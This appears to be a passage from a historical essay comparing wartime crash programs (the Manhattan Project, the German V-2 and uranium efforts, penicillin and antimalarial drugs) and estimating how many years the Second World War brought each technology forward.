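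In September 1944, hours after the first Hanford reactor reached high power, it began to shut itself down. Xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons that the chain reaction needed. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and filling the extra channels made up for the neutrons lost to xenon. Without them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactors. The Department of Energy (2013) dates the first run of Hanford's D reactor with a full load of fuel to December 17, 1944.

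Groves took much the same approach to the electromagnetic plant. His advisers recommended a pilot plant in September 1942 and then withdrew the recommendation, and he froze the design of the first units that autumn. In the chapter *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, Smyth conceded that the designs rested on "shrewd guesses rather than on adequate research". He thought the risk was smaller than for a reactor because the plant consisted of many nearly independent machines, and its builders could improve the later ones while the earlier ones ran. The Berkeley laboratory later designed 71 versions of the part that produced the beam of uranium atoms and 115 of the part that collected them. Some guesses were wrong, and Groves had to send the first magnets back to the manufacturer after they short-circuited in late 1943.

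The gaseous diffusion plant was a four-story building almost half a mile long. Bush's committee decided to start on it without waiting for a ten-stage trial plant, and construction went ahead while chemists were still looking for a barrier that would survive the corrosive uranium gas.

Overlapping the stages also wasted a good deal of research. At Hanford, scientists had to investigate many alternative processes and every conceivable cause of failure. The 1945 Smyth Report judged that a large percentage of the results obtained in 1943 and 1944 would never be used for their original purpose.

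### Rival plants run in series

The planners had treated the methods of separating uranium as competitors, any of which might be enough on its own. By 1944 no single method could do the work in time, so Groves began to combine them.

The first addition was thermal diffusion, which was not on Conant's list. Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, had been using it to separate uranium. In this process, the lighter molecules of a liquid uranium compound drift toward a hot surface and the heavier ones toward a cold one. It used enormous amounts of steam and could never have made bomb material economically. But it could enrich uranium slightly, which was enough to help the electromagnetic plant. Doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed, from 0.7% to 1.4%, would at least double the amount each machine collected. Contractors built a thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge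 in a few months in 1944. It ran on steam from the power station of the unfinished gaseous diffusion plant.

In 1945 the uranium passed through all three plants. Thermal diffusion raised the uranium-235 content to just under 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to several percent, and the electromagnetic machines raised it above 80%. The order suited the strengths of each method. Early stages process huge amounts of material, so equipment size and power consumption matter most. Later stages process much less, and ease of operation and the time the material spends in the plant matter more, according to the Smyth Report.

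The combined plants made uranium slowly. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* projected the first uranium bomb for around August 1, 1945, the second before the end of the year, and others about every sixty days after that. Producing bombs faster depended on plutonium.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium down a gun barrel into another, so that their combined mass exceeds the critical mass. Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico directed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, at first planned to use this method for both materials. Its physicists could not check their work with a small explosion, because neither material explodes below its critical mass, and for most of the project they had hardly any of either.

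The National Academy of Sciences committee had warned in 1941 that a stray neutron could start the chain reaction while the pieces were still coming together. The material would then heat up and blow itself apart early, and the bomb would "fizzle". The first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor arrived at Los Alamos in the spring of 1944 and turned out to have this problem. Some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Earlier samples, made in particle accelerators, had contained very little of it. Six kilograms of plutonium with 1% plutonium-240 emits about 60,000 neutrons a second, or one every 16 microseconds, and a gun needed a hundred microseconds or more to bring the pieces together.

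Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another set of separation plants, which there was no time to build. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides within a few microseconds. Compression also reduces the amount of plutonium needed, because the critical mass is inversely proportional to the square of the density. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, and in August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory around it.

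The air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge probably saved the plutonium bomb from a much longer delay. The reactor was a poor model for the main plant at Hanford after Hanford's design changed, but the managers left it as it was because they wanted a few grams of plutonium quickly. Hanford's own plutonium reached Los Alamos only in early 1945, so without the smaller reactor the discovery would have come most of a year later.

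Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. IEER's *Always the Target* points out that by then everyone connected with the project had known for some time that the bomb would come too late to use against Germany. The German uranium project, which had frightened the Allies into starting theirs, had never come close to producing a weapon. The Allied program still continued at full speed. Los Alamos tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert on July 16. On August 6 an American bomber dropped the untested uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima, and on August 9 another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

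### Money, people and priority

The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The armed forces spent even more on radar. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output. The gaseous diffusion plant cost roughly $510 million, the electromagnetic plant $480 million and Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, cost about $74 million, or 4% of the total.

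At its height in 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, most of them construction workers. Turnover was so high that perhaps half a million people worked on it at some point. Scientists were harder to replace. A Princeton group had its own separation method, which worked on a small scale, but its sponsors ended the work in February 1943, largely so that the staff could move to Los Alamos.

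The project could get money more easily than materials. Bush and Conant warned Roosevelt in June 1942 that a fast program would interfere with other war work. In December, Bush's committee wrote that without the highest priority it could not predict when the bomb would be ready, and that delays might make it not worth pursuing during the war. By then Groves had the right to use the top priority rating, which put his orders ahead of almost everything else in American industry. Copper was so scarce that he borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the electromagnets.

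The government also removed most of the risk for its contractors. Few companies would have accepted such work on ordinary commercial terms. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs. Bush's committee asked that the Army cover any damage from the plants, including damage from a very unlikely accident that would destroy all life over a large area.

### When a bomb might have come without the war

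Scientists and officials made several forecasts before and during the program:

| Forecast | Date expected | Cost expected |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD committee, July 1941 | End of 1943, for the first bomb's material | £5 million (about $20 million) for the plant |
| Compton, May 1941 | Hardly before 1945 | No total for a bomb |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | $80–130 million |
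| Bush, March 1942 | 1944 | No total |
| Bush's committee, December 1942 | A good chance by mid-1945 | $400 million |
| Actual result | July 1945 | $1.9 billion |

The American forecasts were accurate about timing but far too low on cost. Compton's committee thought that a well-funded effort might achieve a chain reaction within 18 months, and the Chicago reactor started about 18 months later. The National Academy's date was also right, but the actual cost was 15 to 24 times its estimate.

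The crash program may have saved time, even though Compton forecast in May 1941 that "normal, high pressure development" could produce a bomb in 1945. He meant 1945 as the earliest likely date, and he assumed that the government would pay for whatever the work required, when nobody knew how much that was. In peacetime, money would have been the main obstacle.

University physicists could plausibly have built a reactor by the late 1940s without any war. Compton's committee estimated that the graphite chain reaction would cost $500,000 to $1 million. A private donor could have afforded that, since the Rockefeller Foundation was already paying most of the cost of a giant particle accelerator at Berkeley. The bomb needed factories costing more than a thousand times as much. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* describes a hypothetical in which peacetime physicists build research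 reactors over several years and gradually ask whether the reactors could generate electricity. This scenario is guesswork, but the small American grants of 1940, made when Europe was already at war, support it.

The Soviet Union is the best country to compare with the United States. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that the research was being kept secret, and American physicists had in fact agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. Stalin approved a small laboratory in 1943 but started a full-scale program only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

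The dates for the two programs are:

| | First controlled chain reaction | Start of full-scale program | First explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | June 1942 | July 1945 (first use in war August 1945) |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | August 1945 | August 1949 |

Both governments committed to full-scale programs before their own scientists had shown that a chain reaction would work, whereas the full-scale radar programs had come after the first demonstrations.

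The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, against three for the United States, but it had a great deal of help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved a year or two. The American government also published the Smyth Report in August 1945. According to an analysis held by ICAAD, the report revealed that all five of the processes it described for making bomb material had succeeded. Above all, Stalin knew that the bomb worked. On the other hand, the war had devastated the Soviet economy, and a richer country starting from the same knowledge might have moved faster. This was also a crash program by a frightened government, so its length is a poor guide to how long a government that felt safe would take.

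If, without the war, physicists had built a reactor in the late 1940s and some government had then felt threatened enough to pay for a bomb, the first test would have come in the early or middle 1950s. This estimate assumes the pace of the Soviet project, plus a year or two for the lack of spies. If no government had felt threatened, the test could have come much later. The war probably brought the bomb forward by five to fifteen years, compared with one to four years for microwave radar.

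## German rockets and the German uranium project, 1932–1945

The German army began secret work on long-range rockets in 1932, and German physicists began military research on uranium in 1939. The rocket program produced the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in combat. The V-2 was a remarkable piece of engineering, but it had almost no effect on the war. The uranium project never produced a working reactor.

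### Twelve years to a missile

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts to its target like an artillery shell. In Germany, the officers who wanted one came from the artillery. In 1918 the German army had used a specially built gun to fire about 320 shells into Paris from 80 miles away. Karl Becker, who headed the army's ballistics section, hoped rockets could go farther and carry more. In late 1932, shortly before Hitler took power, the army recruited Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student from a Berlin rocket club. By the end of 1934 his small group had launched two rockets to heights of more than two kilometers.

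In 1936 Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, specified that the missile that became the V-2 had to carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometers (168 miles). That was twice the range of the Paris gun and a hundred times its payload, as the historian Michael Neufeld notes in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*. A large research center opened at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937.

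The missile needed an engine with 25 tons of thrust. Peenemünde's engineers had a good design for a 1.5-ton engine. They lacked the time to develop a single large injector, so they mounted eighteen of the smaller engine's fuel injectors on one big combustion chamber. A steam turbine drove pumps that forced more than 120 kilograms of alcohol and liquid oxygen into the chamber every second. Some of the alcohol seeped through small holes in the chamber wall and kept it from melting.

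Gyroscopes sensed when the rocket tilted, and graphite vanes in the exhaust steered it back. Another device shut off the engine at a chosen speed, which set the range. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile that starts at an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance of

R = v² / g

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 270 kilometers requires about 1,600 meters per second. Because the range depends on the square of the speed, an error of 1% in the speed moves the point of impact by about 2%, or more than five kilometers. Dornberger's engineers had calculated that the missile would land within a kilometer of its target. Winston Churchill later put the average error of Germany's missiles at more than nine miles.

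### A factory before the first flight

The army ordered a factory for the missile in November 1938, almost four years before one flew successfully. When war broke out, the army's commander demanded that the missile be ready by September 1941 instead of 1943, and Becker soon asked for May 1941. Then Hitler, facing a shortage of ammunition, cut Peenemünde's steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000.

Neufeld concluded from the rocket program's records that disputes over priority delayed it by a few months at most. In his memoirs, Dornberger blamed Hitler's doubts for years of delay, and many popular histories repeat his claim. Competition within the top priority class may have delayed the program by a few more months. Each service tried to get its own orders into that class, and whenever it filled up, officials invented a higher one. By February 1941 they had dropped all but the top two classes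 as meaningless.

The longer delays were technical. The first flight model blew up on the ground in March 1942, and launches in June and August failed. On October 3 a missile flew 190 kilometers, and in December Hitler approved mass production. But when troops began practice launches in Poland in the winter of 1943–44, many missiles broke apart on the way down. By mid-March 1944 only four of 26 successful launches had reached the target area. A factory that opened on schedule would have made missiles the army could not use. Starting production before testing is finished saves time only if the factory is the main source of delay, and in this case testing was.

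Germany began the full-scale V-2 program in 1936, first demonstrated the missile in October 1942, and first used it at scale in September 1944. As with the atomic bomb, the program started before anyone had shown that the weapon would work. The missile arrived about a year later than the army had planned before the war, despite orders to have it ready two years early. Without the war the plan might have slipped further, but most of the speedup probably came from the lavish rearmament of the 1930s. In the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld judged that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space launchers "by as much as a decade". The United States, the Soviet Union and France all hired or took German rocket engineers after the war.

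Fear of a nonexistent rival also helped the program. Dornberger repeatedly told his superiors that Germany was in a missile race with the United States, though he had no intelligence to support this. One of his arguments was that news of the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had dried up since 1938. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred a secret bomb project from a similar lack of publications, so such gaps are weak evidence either way.

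### Forced labor and military results

British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, and Hitler ordered production moved underground. The SS sent prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to enlarge the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen. The prisoners slept there while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had shipped another 3,000 sick or dying prisoners to other camps (Neufeld, 2020, *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*). Skilled German workers had gone to the front, and months before the move Dornberger and his factory managers had taken up a proposal to use camp prisoners, willingly and not because the SS forced them to.

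At least 10,000 prisoners died building the underground factory and producing V-2s there, by Neufeld's count. Nobody has counted the deaths at the program's other sites, but he thinks there could be another 10,000. The missiles killed a little over 5,000 people, mostly in London and Antwerp. Some estimates run as high as 9,000, still below Neufeld's minimum for the factory. The wider camp system around the factory, Mittelbau, killed 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent there. Most of its prisoners worked on construction, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp in Depth*, and it produced very few weapons other than the V-1 and V-2.

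Neufeld puts the cost of the V-2 at around two billion marks ($500 million to $800 million, depending on the exchange rate). An American estimate of about $3 billion for developing the V-1 and V-2, mostly for the V-2, would make the missile more expensive than the atomic bomb and is probably far too high. Even at Neufeld's figure, Germany spent more than 600,000 marks for each missile it fired, and each delivered one ton of explosive. One night of Allied bombing could kill several times as many people as the V-2 did in seven months.

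The German air force built the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft, as a rival to the army's V-2. It started work in spring 1942, ten years after the army hired von Braun, and launched the first V-1s at London in June 1944, almost three months before the V-2. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, estimates that a V-2 cost at least ten times as much to make as a V-1. Germany launched 22,000 V-1s and about 3,000 V-2s. Defenders could shoot down the V-1 but not the V-2, though this advantage was reduced because the Allies diverted fewer guns and aircraft to defending against the V-2. Neufeld thinks the V-2 came too early, before anyone had the guidance or the nuclear warhead that would make it effective, and rejects the common view that it came too late to win the war.

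### Uranium without a reactor

Germany also started early on uranium. In April 1939, four months after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Ministry about a possible nuclear explosive. The army took over the research in September, a month before Roosevelt appointed his uranium committee. Kurt Diebner, an army official, handled administration, and Harteck oversaw both uranium enrichment and heavy water, according to Walker in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics, worked on the theory.

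Like the Americans, the Germans could slow the neutrons in a reactor with either graphite or heavy water. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and found it too high for a chain reaction. His graphite was impure, and even traces of boron absorb many neutrons. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized the problem, but the army judged that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. Heavy water seemed obtainable because Germany had occupied Norway, where the Vemork plant had been the first in the world to make it in quantity.

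The Americans also had trouble with impure graphite, and they pressed their suppliers for a purer product. Germany's reactor work came to depend instead on heavy water from one foreign plant. Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, American bombers attacked it in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock in February 1944.

By then the German authorities had decided against a bomb. In the winter of 1941–42, after the army's defeat outside Moscow, its weapons office reviewed which research could still help in the war and gave up control of the uranium project. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources at hand, according to German History in Documents and Images. Research on reactors continued on a small scale.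 The whole project's budget was about 8 million marks, less than half a percent of what the V-2 cost.

The last German reactor experiment took place in a rock cellar in Haigerloch in early 1945. It used about 1.5 tons each of uranium and heavy water, too little to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's group had achieved one in Chicago more than two years earlier. Allied investigators reached Haigerloch that April. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) argues that they expected a rival bomb program and so mistook this small test reactor for a poor attempt at a bomb.

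### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Some of the best evidence on the German uranium project comes from secret recordings of ten German nuclear scientists. The Allies held them from July 1945 to January 1946 at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones, to learn how close Germany had come to a bomb, according to *Bruno Touschek in Germany after the War* (2019). The listeners transcribed only what they thought important, mainly technical talk, and most of the transcribed text survives only in English translation, according to Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall*.

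When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on August 6, several looked for an explanation that reflected well on them. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn said at once that he did not believe it. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls the account they settled on a "self-serving story". Heisenberg's February 1942 lecture to senior officials, which Physics Today (1995) printed in full, also counts against deliberate obstruction. He told them that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable power, which he would hardly have done if he were trying to keep the bomb from Hitler.

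A milder version of the claim is harder to dismiss. The physicist Klaus Gottstein argues that Heisenberg believed a bomb was possible but impracticable during the war, and was relieved that nobody ordered him to build one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, read the transcripts as proof that Heisenberg had never worked on one. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's view that Heisenberg lacked critical information he could have worked out if he had tried. Lack of interest may explain why no leading physicist campaigned for a bomb, but officials decided how much to spend.

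Heisenberg also made a serious mistake on the night of August 6, when he tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He started from the 80 or so doublings in a bomb's chain reaction and assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimeters before causing a fission. Eighty steps in random directions end, on average, about √80, or nine, steps from the start, so he gave the lump a radius of 54 centimeters. He put its weight at about a ton, though a uranium sphere of that size would weigh more than twelve tons. He wrongly assumed that the lump had to contain the whole chain. The reaction can grow even as neutrons escape, as long as each fission leaves, on average, more than one neutron to cause another, and a far smaller lump achieves that. By August 14 Heisenberg had worked out a much better answer and presented it to his colleagues.

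The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argues in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* that Heisenberg believed during the war that a bomb would take tons of uranium-235. But a report for the army in February 1942 estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, much like the American estimate three months earlier, so the army had a reasonable figure when it made its decision, whatever Heisenberg believed. Bothe's graphite measurement hindered the project more because it slowed the reactor work, but even with a working reactor, Germany would still have lacked the factories for a bomb.

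Because of Nazi persecution, Germany lost many talented Jewish scientists, including Frisch and Peierls. This loss helps explain why Germany had no equivalent of the British MAUD report. Still, the scientists who remained understood the main routes to a bomb, and a shortage of physicists did not determine any of the official decisions of 1942.

The best-supported explanation is that officials thought a bomb would take too long and cost too much to affect the war. In 1940 and 1941 they expected to win quickly and saw little need for a weapon years away. By 1942 they needed weapons soon. The physicists' forecast of three to five years was sound, since the American program took three years from June 1942 with almost unlimited money. Roosevelt had gone ahead on a similar estimate. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said the physicists would not have had the moral courage in the spring of 1942 to ask for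 120,000 workers. Horst Korsching, a younger colleague, said Germany could never have managed cooperation on the American scale. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end, angrily denied this. Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* includes their exchange.

Allied bombing explains little about the decision, because the heaviest raids came later. But the bombing makes it very unlikely that a different decision would have succeeded. Neufeld doubts that Germany, under constant attack, could have built the huge separation plants it needed.

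### Urgency without spare resources

Germany faced a far more immediate threat than the United States did, especially after 1942, and its leaders were desperate for new weapons. But while the United States had enough resources for radar and the atomic bomb at the same time, each new German program had to take steel, workers and electronics from something else the armed forces needed. When Dornberger asked for more electronics capacity in early 1943, he acknowledged that it would have to come from radar.

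A German bomb would have required more than money. Two billion marks was roughly what the United States spent on its gaseous diffusion plant, but such a plant also needed workers, power and safety from air attack. Still, the missile program shows that Germany could mount one very large technical effort, and that its leaders chose badly. They never planned to put a nuclear warhead on the V-2, because they did not expect to have one before the war ended. With conventional explosives, the missile was an extremely expensive way to deliver a one-ton bomb, and it was only accurate enough to hit somewhere in a large city.

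## Penicillin and malaria drugs, 1928–1945

Certain molds produce penicillin, which kills many kinds of bacteria. Quinine, from the bark of the cinchona tree, had for centuries been the standard remedy for malaria, a disease spread by mosquitoes. During the Second World War the Allies needed far more penicillin than anyone could make, and they lost most of their quinine supply. OSRD's medical committee hoped to solve both problems by finding a way to make penicillin without the mold and a better malaria drug than any on the market. The armed forces ended up relying instead on natural penicillin and a German malaria drug from 1932.

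### From a mold to the first patients

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mold on one of his culture plates had killed the bacteria around it. His 1929 paper showed that the mold's broth stopped bacteria from growing in a dish and did not poison rabbits. He did not report trying it on an infected animal, and hardly anyone followed up his work for almost ten years. In 1938, before the war, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began the research at Oxford that led them to penicillin.

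Penicillin breaks down easily, and the broth in which the mold grows contains very little of it. Norman Heatley, a biochemist on Florey's team, found a way to extract it. He made the broth acidic so that the penicillin passed into a solvent, leaving many impurities behind, and then drew it back into clean water. Proper equipment was scarce in wartime, so he designed 400 stackable ceramic vessels to grow the mold in (Short, 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). In August 1940 the team reported that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. Early in 1941 they treated six patients, but had too little of the drug to give proper doses. National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* describes one patient who died when the supply ran out.

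Florey could not persuade British drug companies to make more penicillin, so in July 1941 he and Heatley went to the United States. They visited a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in growing molds, and won the support of A. N. Richards, who chaired the medical committee of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

### From flasks to tanks

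The Peoria scientists fed the mold lactose and corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing, which made it grow much faster. They also looked for strains that produced more penicillin. The best strain came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and according to MIT Technology Review, manufacturers still use its descendants.

The largest gain came from growing the mold in tanks. Left alone, the mold forms a thin film on top of the liquid, so output depends on the surface area. Wartime plans called for a first run of 10,000 gallons, which would cover almost half an acre if spread two centimeters deep. Engineers blow sterile air through the stirred broth in a tank, and the mold grows throughout. But stirring too hard breaks the mold's fine threads and stops production. Stray bacteria can also destroy all the penicillin within three hours, so contamination could now spoil thousands of gallons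 instead of one flask.

In June 1944 Time's *Science* page reported that tanks had cut the growing time from six days to three, and that Peoria's methods had sped up production 150-fold. But a liter of broth still contained only 20 to 60 milligrams of penicillin. Treating a severe infection took about a million units, or 0.6 grams, which required 10 to 30 liters of broth before losses in purification.

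Officials also had to persuade American companies to take part. OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush, met the research directors of Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and Lederle in October 1941. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) reports that three of them would not commit to sharing information, and that Merck worried sharing would break antitrust law. Merck and Pfizer also feared the mold would contaminate their other products. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, several companies agreed to cooperate, but they still withheld some of what they knew. Albert Elder, who later coordinated production for the government, thought a free exchange would have sped up the work.

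By the end of 1942 the United States had made only enough penicillin for about 100 patients. That November a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, and doctors gave penicillin to 13 of the burned survivors. Time's *Medicine* page credited the results with winning over American doctors and ending the manufacturers' trouble getting scarce materials. The results were poor evidence, because the doses were low and the patients also received a sulfa drug, an older treatment for bacterial infections. An Army hospital in Utah provided a better test in early 1943, when it treated wounded soldiers whose infected fractures had not responded to sulfa drugs. The test had no comparison group, but its results convinced the Army. That fall about a dozen companies were building $20 million worth of penicillin plants.

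By Gross and Sampat's figures, American companies made 425 million units of penicillin in the last month of 1943. Monthly output reached 117.5 billion the following June and almost 650 billion a year after that. The first figure probably belongs to mid-1943. HistoryNet gives a total of 21 billion units for 1943, which the companies could not have reached if they were making only 425 million a month in December, and Time's report implies an output of about 400 million in May. At a million units per patient, production rose from roughly 400 treatments a month to more than 100,000 in about a year. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar, and the cost of a full treatment from $200 to under $10.

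### The synthetic rival

OSRD's medical committee expected chemical synthesis to surpass fermentation as a way of making penicillin. Fermentation gave low yields and an impure product, and some chemists promised a synthetic version within months. The committee signed up nine companies, two universities and a government laboratory to work on synthesis, and spent more on it than on natural penicillin. Bush defended pursuing both, writing that synthesis might or might not make the mold obsolete and that the problem was too important to neglect any lead.

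To synthesize penicillin, chemists first needed to know its structure. The molecule has an unusual ring of four atoms at its center, which breaks easily. Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham proposed this ring in late 1943, but Merck's chemists could not confirm it. The British and American molds also made slightly different penicillins, which added to the confusion. X-ray studies of crystals at Oxford settled the question only in early 1945. By December there was still no practical process for synthesizing penicillin, and the American government withdrew its support for the work. John Sheehan of MIT completed the first full synthesis in 1957. The wartime research helped chemists develop semisynthetic penicillins, which are made from the natural product.

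The search for synthetic penicillin may have delayed production of natural penicillin. A cheap synthetic could have made a company's new fermentation plant worthless, and Gross and Sampat cite a historian's claim that this risk slowed investment. The atomic bomb program avoided the problem because the government paid for all the rival plants. Private companies paid nearly three quarters of the $30 million cost of the penicillin plants. The government reduced their risk by letting them write off the cost quickly against tax and by paying prices that covered their costs plus a profit. Any delay probably lasted months at most, since the companies had other reasons to wait. Once the Army wanted the drug, they built quickly, although chemists were still trying to synthesize it.

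### How much time the war saved

In August 1940, researchers showed for the first time that penicillin could cure an infection. The full-scale program began in December 1941, and the drug was first used at scale in the first half of 1944, in time for the Normandy landings. If the program is instead dated from the fall of 1943, when companies were building large plants, it reached large-scale use in less than a year, after a long wait for better yields and proof that the drug worked in patients.

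*The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that Dutch researchers worked out their own production methods during the war and sold penicillin in 1946. Germany began work on the drug in 1942, but by June 1944 its main producer could make only enough to dust on superficial wounds. German doctors had long relied on sulfa drugs, a German invention, and felt less need for a replacement.

The Dutch date suggests that a determined group with few resources could finish about two years after the Americans. In peacetime, without an army to buy the drug, companies might well have waited longer to see whether the chemists succeeded. But British companies would have had more capacity to help Florey in 1941, so the war also caused some delay. A speedup of two to six years seems reasonable.

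### Losing quinine and relearning atabrine

Java supplied 95% of the world's quinine when Japan seized the island in March 1942 (Baird, 2015, *Origins and implications of neglect of G6PD deficiency and primaquine toxicity*). Much of the Pacific war was fought in malarial areas. General Douglas MacArthur warned that for every division facing the enemy, he might have a second in the hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. In April the American government reserved quinine almost entirely for malaria patients and appealed to private owners to hand over their stocks. It also encouraged cinchona planting in Latin America, but the trees take years to yield useful bark.

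The German firm I.G. Farben had introduced a substitute for quinine, atabrine, in 1932, and American factories could make it. Soldiers disliked it because it turned their skin yellow and upset their stomachs, and they blamed it for impotence. Some Americans suspected that the German patent was deliberately misleading and that the American version was impure. OSRD's medical committee spent more than a fifth of its budget on malaria, much of it on the search for a better drug.

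The search covered more than 14,000 compounds. Researchers gave most of them to birds with malaria, tested the promising ones for toxicity in other animals, and tried about 80 on people. Organizing the search took time because many compounds belonged to drug companies, which agreed only in November 1942 on terms that protected their commercial secrets.

Meanwhile, other researchers found that atabrine was reasonably safe and that doctors had been giving it badly. The drug leaves the body slowly, so equal daily doses take a long time to build up. If the body removed a tenth of it each day, a patient taking one tablet a day would eventually have about ten tablets' worth in the body, but would have only 2.7 after three days and would need 22 days to reach nine, too long to wait with a malarial fever. James Shannon's solution was to give a large amount at the start, called a loading dose, and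 then small doses to keep the level up.

After researchers established atabrine's safety in 1943, MacArthur ordered his troops to take it. Australian soldiers had to take one 100-milligram tablet a day in malarial areas and for four weeks after leaving, according to *The Deanes' malarias and the antimalarial drugs in 1939 and the 1940s*. By 1944 malaria among the troops had fallen sharply. Baxter, OSRD's historian, thought that if doctors had understood atabrine in 1941 as well as they did in 1944, the loss of quinine would have caused no concern. A few well-designed dosing studies before the war might have achieved more than the entire wartime search for new compounds.

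### Chloroquine in the files

The best drug to come out of the search was chloroquine, which Hans Andersag had made at an I.G. Farben laboratory in 1934. It was slightly more toxic than atabrine in birds, and after a trial on four patients the company dropped it in favor of a close relative, Sontochin. Coatney (1962), a member of the board that ran the malaria program, traced this history in *Pitfalls in a Discovery*.

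The Americans then overlooked Sontochin. I.G. Farben's American partner, Winthrop, had a sample tested in canaries in January 1941. It worked, but Winthrop did not pass on the results until the companies reached their agreement almost two years later. Early in 1943 the chairman of a review panel mistook it for a different type of chemical and advised against further work. That May a French doctor in North Africa gave the U.S. Army 5,000 Sontochin tablets and his own clinical results. Chemists worked out what the tablets contained, and in November the board learned that it already had the compound in its files, which caused what Coatney described as "havoc bordering on hysteria".

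Sontochin was no more effective than atabrine, but it led the researchers to chloroquine, which they began testing on people in 1944. One dose a week suppressed malaria completely and did not stain the skin. They had worked out the dosing by the summer of 1945, and the board named the drug in 1946. If the panel had read the Sontochin file correctly, chloroquine might have been ready in late 1944, in time for the last year of the war.

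Haste also narrowed the search for a drug to prevent malaria relapses. In vivax malaria, parasites lie dormant in the liver and can cause new attacks months later, which atabrine does not prevent. To be sure of a quick result, the board considered only relatives of pamaquine, an older German drug that prevented relapses but was often toxic. The search produced primaquine in 1950. Like pamaquine, it destroys red blood cells in people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency. Baird pointed out in 2015 that doctors still had no other drug against relapse.

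### Infecting patients and prisoners

Before penicillin, doctors sometimes treated advanced syphilis by giving patients malaria, because the fever helped fight the infection in the brain. Researchers tested malaria drugs on these patients, many of whom were in mental hospitals. Coatney recalled in *Reminiscences* (1985) that the program ran out of suitable patients and turned to the federal prison in Atlanta. On March 17, 1944, his team let infected mosquitoes bite the first 15 prisoners. Each man was to receive $50 (later $250) and six months off his sentence.

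Coatney said he had warned the men how ill they might become, and that they came forward "like a wave". But he was defending his own project, and it is hard for a prisoner to refuse an offer of earlier release. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* describes such inducements as a mix of coercion and manipulation. American rules now bar prisoners from experiments like these.

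Other experiments had even less justification. During the war, the US Public Health Service studied venereal disease in prisoners at Terre Haute, Indiana. It then moved the research to Guatemala, where its doctors infected prisoners, soldiers and mental patients without their consent. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes the program's director, who wrote in 1947 that parts of the work were impractical in the postwar United States.

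Deliberate infection saved time in the malaria program. Researchers could choose the strain and the day of infection, and compare several doses at once, without waiting for soldiers to fall ill. White (2013), in *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations in Antimalarial Dose Optimization*, credits such studies with establishing atabrine's loading dose and the standard chloroquine regimen. By contrast, White found that doctors at first gave seven of the twelve malaria drugs in use in 2013 at doses that were too low.

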